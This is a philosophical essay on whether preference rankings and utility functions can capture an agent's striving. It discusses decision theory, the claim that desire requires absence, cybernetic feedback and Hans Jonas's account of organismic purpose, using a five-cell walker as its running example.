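# Can a timeless ranking of outcomes represent an agent's striving?

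## The question and the concepts it needs

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind an agent's choices, and reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, trains agents with numerical rewards. Both describe what an agent wants by ranking outcomes, usually with a function that gives better outcomes higher numbers. Striving seems different because it takes time. An agent that strives is in one condition, works toward another, and corrects its course on the way. How much of this process can a ranking represent? For example, a walker in a row of five cells might stand in the second cell and want to be in the fifth.

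The simplest ranking that represents the want puts cell 5 at the top and ties the other four cells below it. This ranking doesn't represent the walker's being in cell 2 or its walking. It would fit a walker in cell 4 equally well, or one who reached cell 5 an hour ago. The last case is a problem for the view that an agent can desire only what it lacks. A finer ranking, with each cell better than the one to its left, puts cell 3 above cell 2 but still doesn't represent the step from 2 to 3, because it compares only locations.

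The phrase "wants to be in the fifth" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She might want to possess a cup or to drink one, and to do so soon or merely someday, so four different conditions could satisfy her desire. Similarly, the walker might want to reach cell 5 once, finish there, or stay there for good. A ranking of cells is the same in all three cases. To distinguish them, one has to rank something that lasts longer than a moment.

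### The vocabulary, on five cells

An agent's *preference ordering* ranks possible outcomes from worse to better, with ties allowed. Theorists usually require it to be complete (the agent can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if cell 5 is at least as good as cell 4, and cell 4 is at least as good as cell 3, then cell 5 is at least as good as cell 3). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, when there are finitely many outcomes, an ordering has a *utility function* if and only if it meets these two conditions. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a preferred outcome gets a higher number. The numbers 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 represent the walker's simple ranking, and 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 represent the finer one.

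A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment. Here it is just the number of the walker's cell. A *history* is a whole sequence of states, together with the agent's actions where they matter. For example, 2, 3, 4, 5 is one history and 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is another. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation it may meet, such as "step right in cells 1 to 4, stay put in cell 5".

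Getting from a ranking to a policy requires a *choice rule*, which turns a ranking and beliefs into an action. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which means weighting the utility of each possible result by its probability, adding these up, and taking the action with the highest total. The walker's beliefs are simple, since every step moves her one cell, but her ranking still does not settle what she does. Suppose cell 5 has utility 1 and the rest have 0, and she applies the rule to the next step only. Going left, going right and standing still all lead to a cell worth 0, so they are tied. If she applies the rule to the next three steps together, going right three times is the only plan that ends in cell 5. With the finer ranking, applying the rule to the next step alone is enough to make her go right.

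Reinforcement learning usually assigns numbers to steps. A *Markov reward* is a number the agent receives at each step that depends only on the current state and action (or on the transition). For example, the walker might receive 1 for the step into cell 5, where the walk ends, and 0 for any other step. Adding a bonus for having visited cell 1 earlier would break this condition, because the reward for the step from 4 to 5 would then depend on whether the walker had visited cell 1.

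A *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the direct route earns 0.9² = 0.81, because the reward comes on the third step, two steps after the first. A route that visits cell 1 on the way takes five steps and earns 0.9⁴, about 0.66. Without discounting, both routes earn 1.

Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, according to which an agent's goal amounts to maximising accumulated reward. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it stands for, which they treat as preferences over policies, or whole ways of behaving. One could also rank cells or histories, and the choice will matter a good deal.

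### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

An ordering of the cells does not settle which gambles the walker should take. Suppose she can choose between cell 4 for certain and a coin toss between cells 2 and 5. If cells 1 to 5 have utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the coin toss averages 2.5, so cell 4, worth 3, is better. If cell 5 is worth 10 instead of 4, the order of the cells is the same, but the coin toss averages 5.5 and is better. Expected utility can therefore guide her choice only if the sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful, as well as their order.

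Frank Ramsey in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used gambles to measure the gaps. One can adjust the odds of a gamble between cell 5 and cell 1 until the walker is indifferent between the gamble and standing in cell 4. If this happens when the chance of cell 5 is 3/4, then cell 4 has utility 3/4 on a scale where cell 1 has utility 0 and cell 5 has utility 1.

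Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved when such numbers exist. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes, and it has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
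- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

That function is unique only up to scale and zero point. If u fits the preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both fit the same temperatures. If cell 1 gets the number 1 and cell 5 gets 5, cell 4 must get 4, which is still three-quarters of the way up. Such changes preserve the ratios between gaps in utility but can move the zero. A utility of 0 for cell 2 therefore does not measure discontent at being there, and no particular number marks the point at which the walker has enough.

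Theorists often defend transitivity with a "money pump" argument. Suppose the walker finds cell 4 at least as good as cell 3, and cell 5 at least as good as cell 4, but strictly prefers cell 3 to cell 5. Starting in cell 3, she is willing to swap it for 4, then 4 for 5, and then to pay a little to swap 5 for 3. She is back where she began with less money. The argument is persuasive, but because the trades happen over time, it works only if her ranking stays the same through all three. If she changed her mind along the way, she would have paid for that change, which is not obviously irrational.

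Independence has a famous counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s. In one version, many people prefer $2,400 whichever of a hundred tickets is drawn to a lottery with $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Replacing the $2,400 on those 66 tickets with nothing in both options leaves a choice between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people prefer the $2,500. Only the part shared by both options has changed, so independence rules out this pair of preferences. The philosopher John Broome responds by describing the outcomes more fully, so that winning nothing after passing up a sure $2,400 may be a different outcome from merely winning nothing. Whether or not this rescues the axiom, it shows how little the theorem restricts what an outcome is. An outcome may be a cell, but its description may also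 include how the walker got there or what she gave up.

### Three senses of "atemporal"

It is tempting to complain that a ranking of outcomes is "atemporal" and that striving is not. The word covers three different properties.

A ranking is *tenseless* if it can be stated without saying which moment is present. "Cell 5 at noon is better than cell 4 at noon" expresses the same preference whether it is said at eleven o'clock or at one.

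A ranking is *state-based* if it ranks momentary states and not processes. If we rank walkers only by the cell they are in, a walker who crossed the row on foot to cell 5 and a walker whom someone dropped there rank equally.

A ranking is *settled in advance* if it is complete before the pursuit begins and does not change during it. The walker ranks all five cells before her first step, and a fine view from cell 4 does not change the order.

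A ranking can have one of these properties without the others. Economists have long ranked consumption streams, which are bundles of goods with dates attached. Such a ranking includes times and is not state-based, but it is tenseless because no date in it counts as today. Representing the present requires a *centred history*, which is a history with one point marked as "now" for the agent. A walker who rewrites her ranking of cells at every step has a state-based ranking that is not settled in advance.

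Utility theory can apply to whole trajectories as well as to states. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to trajectories, by which he means complete runs from the first step to the last. He uses "history" for what the agent has seen and done so far. The objection that a ranking of states misses how the agent moves between them is therefore an objection to state-based rankings, and someone who ranks trajectories can accept it.

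The axioms also don't require a ranking to last. The basic theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, concerns an agent's preferences and choice at one point in time. It is a further assumption that the ranking stays fixed over a series of choices. Ulysses is the standard example of someone who cannot rely on this assumption. He wants to sail home but predicts that the sirens' song will make him want to stay, so he considers having his crew tie him to the mast.

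### Two readings of "represent"

The word "represent" is also ambiguous. An agent whose preferences satisfy the four axioms behaves, in Levine's phrase, "as if" it were maximising expected utility. On the *as-if reading*, a utility function only predicts or summarises behaviour, and nothing inside the walker has to correspond to it. On the *explanatory reading*, the function describes something in the agent, such as a desire, that explains the behaviour.

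Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the corresponding views behaviourism and mentalism. Behaviourists hold that preferences and beliefs merely redescribe people's dispositions to behave, while mentalists hold that they are as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either. Dietrich and List defend mentalism against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. They reply that a theory's content is distinct from the evidence for it, just as archaeologists dig up pots and pans but have theories about how people lived.

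In the row of cells, walkers can take the same step for different reasons. One steps right because she wants cell 5. Another steps right because he wants cell 1 and is holding the map upside down. Levine points out that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. A third walker may step right from habit, with no goal at all. Abel and Ho describe how psychologists test for this in animals. The experimenters move the water in a maze to a new place, and if a rat with little training stops running to the old one, that is evidence of a goal rather than a mere habit. The evidence is still behaviour, but it is evidence of a difference in what produces the behaviour, which fits the distinction that Dietrich and List draw.

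The choice of reading also affects the axioms. If preferences are just choices, completeness holds automatically, because the agent must choose something. If they are judgements about what is better, an agent may have no judgement about, for example, whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements of this kind. But Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that although the mentalistic reading is better for describing agents, a theory of how they ought to choose needs the behaviouristic one. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, goes further and recommends a behavioural reading of preference even to theorists who want everyday psychological explanations.

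Whether a timeless ranking can represent striving may therefore depend on whether we use the as-if or the explanatory reading. Suppose someone pushes the walker back to cell 1 and she sets off again. On the as-if reading, a ranking represents her striving if maximising it yields the steps she takes, including this recovery, whatever she is thinking. But she may think "I am not there yet", and that thought may help get her moving. If it does, a ranking that leaves it out is incomplete on the explanatory reading, even if it predicts every step she takes.

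## Must the object of a desire be absent?

A ranking that puts cell 5 first still puts it first after the walker gets there. If nobody can desire what they already have, the ranking no longer represents a desire of the walker's once she arrives. The idea that desire requires a lack is more than two thousand years old, but its defenders have disagreed about what has to be lacking, and some versions are much easier to defend than others.

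### Socrates and the healthy man

In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates asks the poet Agathon whether a lover has the thing he loves and desires. Agathon says probably not. Socrates replies that this is necessarily so, not just probably, because whatever desires something must lack it. He says a tall man cannot wish to be tall, or a strong man to be strong.

Socrates then raises an objection himself. Healthy people say that they want to be healthy, and rich people say that they want to be rich. He answers that these people have their health or money now "whether they wish it or not", so they cannot desire to have it now. He says they want to have it in the future too, and they do not yet have that future health or money.

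This answer assumes that people's present condition does not depend on what they want. That is true of the tall man. But a guest may still be at a party only because she wants to be there, so it is odd to tell her that she is there whether she wishes it or not.

Federico Lauria's *The Logic of the Liver* quotes several later defenders of the idea. For Aquinas, the object of concupiscence (roughly, the appetite for pleasure) is a pleasurable good considered as absent, much as the object of memory is something considered as past. Descartes held that desire always concerns the future, even when we only want to keep a good we have. Locke described desire as the uneasiness a person feels at the absence of something whose enjoyment would delight him. Sartre thought desire was doomed to fail because the pleasure of satisfying it ends it.

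Hobbes held the mildest version of the view that the object of a desire must be absent. He thought that "desire" and "love" name the same attitude, which we call "desire" when its object is absent and usually "love" when it is present. If he is right, someone who gets what she wanted keeps the same attitude and only the word for it changes, so a ranking could represent that attitude both before and after she gets it.

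### The death of desire principle

Lauria (2017), in *The 'Guise of the Ought-to-Be'*, imagines that Sam wants to see Niagara Falls and Mary takes him there. As they enjoy the view, Sam says, "I want to see Niagara Falls." Mary is astonished, since he is already seeing them. Sam might want to keep seeing the Falls, but that is a different desire. Lauria concludes that a desire for something ends once the person represents it as actual, which he calls the "death of desire principle". Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on desire, list the principle among the dogmas about desire. In their example, someone wants to climb Mount Etna, and his desire ends once he has climbed it.

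The principle has to be about a person's belief that he has what he wants, whether or not he has it. Suppose Sam is standing at Niagara but thinks he is at Victoria Falls. He may well still want to see Niagara, although he is seeing it. The belief must also be fairly confident, because someone who thinks it slightly more likely than not that a friend's plane has landed safely can still desire that it has. And it must be about the present or the past, because people often want to go to Los Angeles while believing that they will. Lauria's version is roughly that if someone believes with enough confidence that p obtains or has obtained, then she does not desire p at that time.

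Lauria regards this as psychologically impossible, so he thinks Sam must be misdescribing his own state of mind. He rejects the alternative that Sam is merely irrational, like a capricious person who gets what she wants and still wants it, because the usual marks of irrationality are missing. He argues that believing something is so is no evidence against its being good, and therefore gives no reason to stop desiring it. He allows a possible exception for someone who wants to have the desire itself, whatever happens, and so maintains it.

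Lauria uses the principle against the view that to desire something is to evaluate it positively. Positive evaluations can persist when we believe that their object obtains, and some require that belief. For example, someone can be happy that Mary is on his side only if he believes that she is. If desire were a positive evaluation, we would expect it to persist too. A defender may answer that desire is a special kind of evaluation that ends when its object obtains, but Lauria finds this ad hoc, since nothing about evaluation explains why this kind should behave differently. He proposes that to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be. In his view, a state of affairs that is already actual can no longer be required to obtain, which is why the desire ends.

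The argument applies to rankings because a preference ordering consists of comparative evaluations, and seeing the Falls may compare with not seeing them in the same way before and after the trip. But Lauria's own proposal may not do better. Prisoners ought to get enough food, and this seems just as true in a prison where they do. An "ought" that lapses once someone has met it fits tasks, such as returning a book, better than it fits standing requirements like this one.

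### Cross's argument against desire as belief

A related argument concerns the view that desires are beliefs. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) describe this as the "anti-Humean" idea that a rational agent desires something to the extent that she believes it to be good. David Lewis formalized the idea in order to refute it. For every proposition A, there is supposed to be a proposition A° (pronounced "A halo") that A would be good. In the version that *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* discusses, the probability of A° equals the expected value of A.

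On a simpler version of the thesis, desiring p amounts to believing a certain proposition about p's value. The philosopher Charles Cross showed that this version is incompatible with the principle that one cannot desire what one believes to be true.

1. Ann desires that her sister has got home, and has no belief either way about whether she has.
2. By the desire-as-belief thesis, Ann believes that her sister's getting home would be good.
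3. A message arrives, and Ann adds to her beliefs that her sister has got home. The new belief contradicts none of the old ones, so she keeps them all. Logicians call this an expansion of her beliefs.
4. She therefore still believes that her sister's getting home would be good. By the thesis, she still desires it.
5. But she now believes that it has happened. By the death of desire principle, she does not desire it.

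Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, and an agent like Ann is surely possible, so at least one of the two theses is false. Cross takes this as a new reason to deny that desires are beliefs, but someone who doubts the death of desire principle could use the same steps to reject that principle instead.

Ann's desire cannot be the belief that her sister's return would be good *and has not happened yet*. The message would remove that belief, which would avoid the contradiction, but Ann could not have held it in step 1, when she did not know whether her sister was home. Hájek and Pettit's "indexicality loophole" in Lewis's argument is more promising. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's state of mind, the belief that amounted to the desire before the message may not amount to it afterwards, and step 4 would not follow.

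Lewis's own refutation makes the opposite assumption, that learning that A is true leaves the desire for A unchanged. This holds in decision theory because the expected value of A is an average over the possible situations in which A is true. By the thesis, learning A must then also leave the probability of A° unchanged, whatever else the agent believes. But sometimes that probability does change. Suppose that A and A° are independent and that each has a probability of 1/2. If the agent learns that at least one of them is true, the probability of A° rises to 2/3. If she then learns that A is true, it falls back to 1/2.

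So Lewis assumes that a desire persists when the agent learns that its object is actual, and Cross assumes that it does not. They cannot both be right about the same attitude. The value that decision theorists calculate clearly does persist, so if some attitude of Sam's ends at Niagara, it is not the value he assigns to seeing the Falls.

### Absent, believed absent, or still to come

"One can desire only what is absent" could mean that the object does not obtain, that the agent believes it does not obtain, or that it lies in the future. Sam's mistake about which waterfall he is watching refutes the claim about actual absence. Ann's case refutes the claim about believed absence, because she desires something without believing either that it obtains or that it does not. Lauria's principle survives both cases because it requires only that the agent not believe that she has what she wants.

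The remaining claim, made by the philosopher L. W. Sumner, is that desire is by nature directed at the future. But people seem to have desires about the past. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, describes Helen, who sang karaoke as a student without caring how well she did it. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and desires that she sang well on those evenings. She does not know whether she did, so she does not believe that the object of her desire is absent. If she did sing well, that object is neither absent nor future.

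Helen's case is consistent with the death of desire principle, since she would presumably stop desiring that she had sung well if a recording convinced her that she had. But the case is hard to reconcile with Sumner's claim. He could reply that Helen only hopes or wishes that she sang well, and doesn't desire it. This would save his claim by making it mostly a rule about how to use the word "desire", much like Hobbes's distinction between desire and love.

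Requiring the object of a desire to be absent also creates a problem for theories on which people's lives go well when they get what they desire. Choo treats desires about the present as the easy case for such theories, because the person benefits while she has both the desire and its object. According to concurrentism, one of the views he considers, people benefit only at such times. If Sumner is right that all desires are for the future, a concurrentist must conclude that nobody ever benefits from getting what they want. If Lauria is right, people benefit only until they notice that they have it. Both conclusions are hard to believe, although a critic of these theories might welcome them.

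### Wanting to keep what one has

Some philosophers reject the death of desire principle outright. Lauria and Deonna explain that, for Graham Oddie, to desire something is for it to appear good to you. On this view, Juliet's longing for Kyoto is Kyoto's appearing good to her. Kyoto could still appear good to her after she moved there, so her desire need not end when she arrives.

Chris Heathwood offers a counterexample, which Lauria discusses at length. A man called Cheapskate has left his dirty car outside when it starts to rain. An acquaintance suggests that he must want the car to be in the garage. Cheapskate replies that he wants it to be right where it is, because the rain will wash it for free. Heathwood takes this reply to be literally true. The man wants something that he knows is already the case, not something in the future.

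Lauria replies, as Socrates did to the healthy man, that the desire is about the future. Cheapskate wants his car to *stay* where it is. Similarly, Lauria points out, someone who wants to be in the café where he is sitting would naturally say that he wants to stay. Lauria also imagines that the car is in the right place for an instant and then vanishes. Its owner would be disappointed, which suggests that he wanted more than that instant. Lauria admits that this is not decisive, because the owner would also be disappointed if he had a lasting desire about where the car is at each moment. He claims only to have shifted the burden of proof.

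Even that claim may be too strong. The disappointment is good evidence that the owner wanted the car to remain outside, but no evidence that this was all he wanted. People usually want to keep something because they already benefit from having it.

Lauria gives a similar account of cravings that grow when fed. Mary eats some salted peanuts and then wants peanuts more than she did before. He suggests that she now wants *more* peanuts, that a new desire of the same type has replaced the one she fulfilled, or that she now wants the craving itself to stop. On each description, she has no desire that she believes she has fulfilled. He argues that if she had a single desire throughout, its object would have to be a conjunction, peanuts now and peanuts again later, which is an implausible account of what someone wants when she reaches for peanuts.

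These descriptions are plausible for peanuts. But the more freely we can redescribe desires, the less the principle rules out. If we count every desire that seems to outlive its fulfilment as a new desire with a new object, no example could refute the principle, and it would reflect how we count desires more than what people can want.

### "I live in Bolivia because I want to"

The linguist Sabine Iatridou gives an example that is harder to redescribe. Someone can naturally say, "I live in Bolivia because I want to live in Bolivia." The speaker lives there, knows that she does, and is talking about the present.

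The Bolivia sentence is a problem for theories that build absence into the meaning of "want", because they would make it a contradiction. *A theory of bouletic reasoning*, a psychological study of how people reason about desires ("bouletic" means "concerning desire"), treats such verbs as fundamentally counterfactual, so that "X wants P" should imply that P is not the case. *Reasoning about want* gives the example of Jiro, who wants to be a pilot. It seems reasonable to conclude that Jiro is not a pilot, but this need not follow from the meaning of "want". If Jiro were already a pilot, the speaker would normally have said so, so listeners can infer that he is not.

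One could give the continuation reply again, that the speaker wants to *go on* living in Bolivia, but she is explaining why she lives there now, and a desire about next year does not obviously explain that. Last year's desire to be there this year may explain it, but then she should have said "because I wanted to". Her present tense suggests that she has the desire while she lives in Bolivia, and that it keeps her there.

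Irene Heim, also a linguist, ran into a similar problem in her work on the meaning of "want" in the early 1990s. On accounts like hers, "John wants to go to the movies" is true if, among the possible situations compatible with his beliefs, John prefers the ones where he goes over the ones where he doesn't. The comparison needs situations of both kinds. If John already believes that he is going, his beliefs rule out every situation where he doesn't go, so he has nothing to compare. The account therefore rules out wanting anything one is sure will happen, which is even stronger than the death of desire principle.

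The sentence "John hired a babysitter because he wants to go to the movies tonight" poses a problem. John has decided to go and is confident that he will, yet he still wants to. Heim's solution, as Goncharov (2020) describes it, is to make the comparison over a wider set of situations, which isn't restricted by John's decision about how to act. That set includes evenings on which he stays at home, and he prefers the ones on which he goes to the movies. Goncharov argues that this need not be a special stipulation about "want" and tries to derive it from a general rule against revising one's beliefs with contradictions.

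Heim's solution also works for Bolivia. If we set aside the speaker's decision to live there, we can compare her life in Bolivia with one in Peru. The solution works for Heathwood's example too, because Cheapskate could move his car. The tall man is different. No decision of his keeps him tall, so setting his decisions aside changes nothing, and Socrates's view is well supported in this case. Even Sam's remark sounds normal if Mary asks why he is still standing at the railing and he answers, "Because I want to see the Falls." He could leave, but he stays because he wants to look.

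Grammar provides some further evidence. Von Fintel and Iatridou's *Prolegomena to a theory of X-marking* (2023) studies the extra marking that separates "If Miranda knew the answer, Emily would know the answer" from "If Miranda knows the answer, Emily knows the answer". Several languages also use this marking to distinguish wishes from wants. English has a trace of it in "I wish I had a brother", where the past tense "had" is about a present lack. Since there is a special form for desiring what one believes one does not have, the plain form need not imply that belief. This evidence is only suggestive, because the marking does not always indicate that something is false. A doctor who believes that Jones took arsenic can argue for that diagnosis by saying, "If Jones had taken arsenic, he would have exactly the symptoms he has."

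### What remains of the gap

The death of desire principle is most convincing for things that one does or gets once, such as climbing Etna or seeing Niagara Falls for the first time. The desire seems to end when the person believes that she has succeeded, and Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's logic of intention defines an achievement goal as something the agent believes is currently false. But someone can want a lasting condition, such as living in Bolivia, for as long as she has it, provided that her own choices rule out some alternative. The gap is then between what she has and what she would otherwise have. Desire therefore often involves a gap between the present and a later success, but does not require one.

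A ranking can represent both kinds of desire without changing when the walker arrives. Suppose she wants to be in cell 5 and to remain there. Once she arrives, she still wants to be there, just as the Bolivian resident still wants to live in Bolivia, so the utilities 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 are as accurate as they were when she was in cell 2. They are also still useful, because they explain why she does not step left and why she would come back if someone pushed her.

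Now suppose she only wants to have visited cell 5 once. A ranking of cells is wrong for this desire, since it would keep her there for good. A ranking of histories works better if it places every history that includes a visit to cell 5 above every history that does not, and treats histories within each group as tied. While she is in cell 2, some of the histories open to her include a visit and others do not, so the ranking favours walking right. Once she has reached cell 5, every history still open to her includes a visit, so they all tie and the ranking no longer favours any step. The desire has stopped guiding her, although the ranking has not changed. The death of desire is therefore an objection to ranking states when the desire is for a single success, but not to ranking outcomes as such.

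The shortfall between an agent's expectation and the value of the best outcome does not reliably measure her feeling of lack. It does fit some cases. Suppose the walker is in fog and thinks it equally likely that she is in cell 4 or in cell 5. Her expectation is 0.5, which is 0.5 short of the best outcome. When the fog lifts and she sees that she is in cell 5, the shortfall drops to zero, as the principle would lead us to expect. But if she is in cell 2, has decided to walk right and is certain to reach cell 5, her expectation for where she will end up is already 1, so the shortfall is zero even though she has three steps to go. The account of "want" that Heim had to repair has the same fault.

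The repair is also the same, and the choice rule already contains it, because maximising expected utility compares actions without assuming which one the agent will choose. When the walker is in cell 2 with three steps left, going right leads to a cell worth 1 and standing still leaves her in a cell worth 0. When she is in cell 5 with one step left, standing still is worth 1 and going left is worth 0. The difference is 1 both times, so she stands to lose as much by choosing badly after she has arrived as she does on her way. We therefore can't distinguish longing from contentment by this difference alone. We also need to know where she is now, or where she thinks she is, and a tenseless ranking does not include that.

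## What striving adds to desire

Someone may badly want good weather tomorrow and still do nothing about it. The choice rule can explain this, since the chance of rain is the same whatever she does tonight. But people also do nothing about things they could change. A man with a piano in the house may want for years to play it and never start, while his neighbour, whose desire to play is no stronger, practises every evening. A decision theorist will say that he must prefer to keep his evenings free, and that a ranking would show this if its outcomes included the practice. That may well explain why he never starts, but it does not explain what his neighbour is doing when she practises.

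The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe treated the neighbour's kind of wanting as the basic kind. In *Intention* (1957) she wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". She set aside wishes, hopes and feelings of desire, because people can have all of these without doing anything to get what they want. Her example of trying is a dog that smells meat behind a door and scratches around the edges and snuffles along the bottom to get it. For Anscombe, trying requires both moving towards a thing and knowing of it in some way, so only a creature with sensation can try.

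Behaviour that looks like striving is a sign of desire, but it does not define desire. A paralysed man may want a glass of water that he cannot reach for, and an actor may scratch at a door that he has no wish to open. But when a dog tries one part of a door, fails, and tries another, it does something that we could not infer from a ranking of places in the house.

### Purpose as the correction of error

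Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, had already described behaviour of this kind without mentioning sensation. Their paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They consider only how an object and its surroundings affect each other, not the object's inner structure. Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone's flight is not active, because the energy comes from the thrower. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event.

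They deny that every machine is purposeful in this sense. Engineers design a roulette wheel to move without purpose. A clock is useful, but its hands are not working towards any final position. A target-seeking torpedo is different because reaching a goal is part of how it works. Signals from the target show how far the torpedo is off course, this error determines how it turns, the turn changes the error, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this *negative feedback* because the signals restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot the goal.

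Feedback of this kind can fail even when the desire is intact. Rosenblueth and his co-authors describe patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when he is asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. A badly designed machine that follows a moving light fails in the same way, overshooting further with each correction until it misses. The patient presumably wants the water as much as anyone does, but he lacks the ability to make corrections of the right size. This ability must therefore be something in addition to the desire.

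Striving is more like a cat chasing a mouse than a snake striking at a frog. Both behaviours are purposeful, but the snake strikes so fast that signals from the frog probably cannot alter the movement once it has begun. The cat keeps adjusting as it runs, and it also predicts, heading for where the mouse is going to be.

This account adds to a ranking an error that depends on where the agent is now. When the walker is in cell 2 and her goal is cell 5, her error is three cells. If someone pushes her back to cell 1, the error grows to four, but her ranking of the cells stays the same. The account also does not require the future to influence the present. A torpedo, for example, responds only to signals that have already reached it. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes, had been discredited mainly because people took it to involve causes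 that come later than their effects.

The phrase "signals from the goal" causes a problem, however, when the goal is absent. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that a cat may crouch in front of a mouse hole when there is no mouse inside. The cat is surely waiting for a mouse, but it can't be receiving signals from one. We can plausibly repair the account by saying that the cat compares what it perceives with an internal standard of success. But then the cat's purpose depends on something inside the cat, which the behaviouristic method was supposed to leave out.

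### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought no such repair would be enough. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) he accused the cyberneticians of confusing *serving* a purpose with *having* one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the navy that fired it, but it has no interest in sinking the ship. Its sensor drives its rudder directly. According to Jonas, an animal's interest in the result comes between its perceiving and its moving, and without such an interest there is only a mechanism whose movements happen to suit somebody else.

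Jonas traces this interest to metabolism. A car that runs out of petrol can stand in a garage for a year and run again once refilled, and the petrol never becomes part of the car. Food does become part of an animal's body, and an animal that goes without it for too long cannot be started again. A machine exists whether or not it is running, while an organism exists only by keeping itself going. Jonas uses the term "needful freedom" for the organism's ability to replace all of its matter over time, together with its need to keep doing so.

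Jonas contrasts an organism with an old ship. Carpenters may replace the ship's planks one by one until none of the original wood remains, but they do so because they care about the ship, and they need to do so only when planks decay. An organism constantly replaces its own parts, and on Jonas's view it does so for its own sake.

Plants meet their needs continuously, with almost no delay, because their roots are in the soil and their leaves are in the light. Jonas thinks that this leaves no room for desire. An animal's food is usually somewhere else, and getting it takes time. In *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, a review of the book, Ezequiel Di Paolo explains that perception and action bridge the distance in space between need and satisfaction, and emotion bridges the interval in time. To catch an antelope, a cheetah must see it and be able to run, but it must also stay hungry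 until the chase ends. Otherwise it might lie down again even though it could see the antelope and was able to catch it.

Jonas can therefore answer the question about the two neighbours. The man who never practises can see the piano and move his hands, but his desire does not sustain him through the months between the first scales and the first sonata. An animal's goal has to keep mattering to it while out of reach, and emotion makes this possible.

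It is less clear that all such goals come from the need to stay alive. Di Paolo considers Jonas's argument firm for metabolism, where an organism's own activity separates what helps it survive from what does not. He finds the step to animal life only intuitively convincing, and he asks whether an animal's values could go beyond the value of life from which they are supposed to derive. Leon Kass raised a related objection with Jonas in person, that Jonas's account leaves out reproduction. Jonas reportedly called it the most serious objection anyone had raised. Pacific salmon, for example, stop feeding, fight their way upstream, spawn and die, so they are not striving to keep themselves alive.

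The evidence for purpose is also open to question. *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) explains that Jonas bases his case for the reality of purpose on phenomenology, the study of experience as we live through it, and not on scientific explanation. He imagines a purely mathematical God who could follow every particle that passes through a body and would still not see that the body needs anything. We can see it because we have been hungry ourselves. This is persuasive about other people and fairly persuasive about cheetahs, but the analogy with our own hunger is very weak for an amoeba.

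### Where the goal comes from

One might try to draw Jonas's distinction without relying on inner experience, by asking where a system's goal comes from. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) take this approach in *A Matter of Time*, a theory of biological agency, where they observe that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. If a system were an agent whenever an observer could identify a state it tends to return to, all four would be agents. But the standard by which a thermostat succeeds or fails comes from the person who sets it. A cell's parts help to maintain the whole that keeps them working, so the standard comes from the cell's own organisation.

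A cell's enzymes, for example, speed up chemical reactions, wear out, and have to be replaced. The cell builds the replacements with machinery that itself depends on enzymes. These processes run at different speeds, and López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that a self-producing organisation can therefore exist only over time. A list of the molecules present at one instant describes the cell's parts but not the process by which they rebuild one another.

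A ranking of states does not capture whether a cell maintains itself. We could rank every state in which the cell is alive above every state in which it is dead, and the cell would behave as if it were climbing the ranking. But the same ranking would fit a cell that a technician kept alive by injecting fresh enzymes every hour. The two cells would be in equally good states, but only the first would be maintaining itself.

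López-Díaz and Gershenson call an organisation goal-directed if its activity is biased towards keeping it viable, and they reserve "agency" for one that also adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in light of possible futures. A cell that patches its membrane would be goal-directed, while a cell that moved towards food before running short of it would be a better candidate for an agent. The two researchers present their theory as a research programme with provisional tests, and they deny that an internal source of goals is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

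The cybernetic reply is that the source of a goal is separate from its pursuit. Rosenblueth and colleagues knew that organisms are made largely of proteins and machines largely of metal, and that nerves are much slower than electronic circuits. But they held that the same analysis of behaviour applies to both, and that nobody had yet found a qualitative difference that would require separate methods. They also imagined robots built like mammals, and remarked that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, whether born or made in a laboratory.

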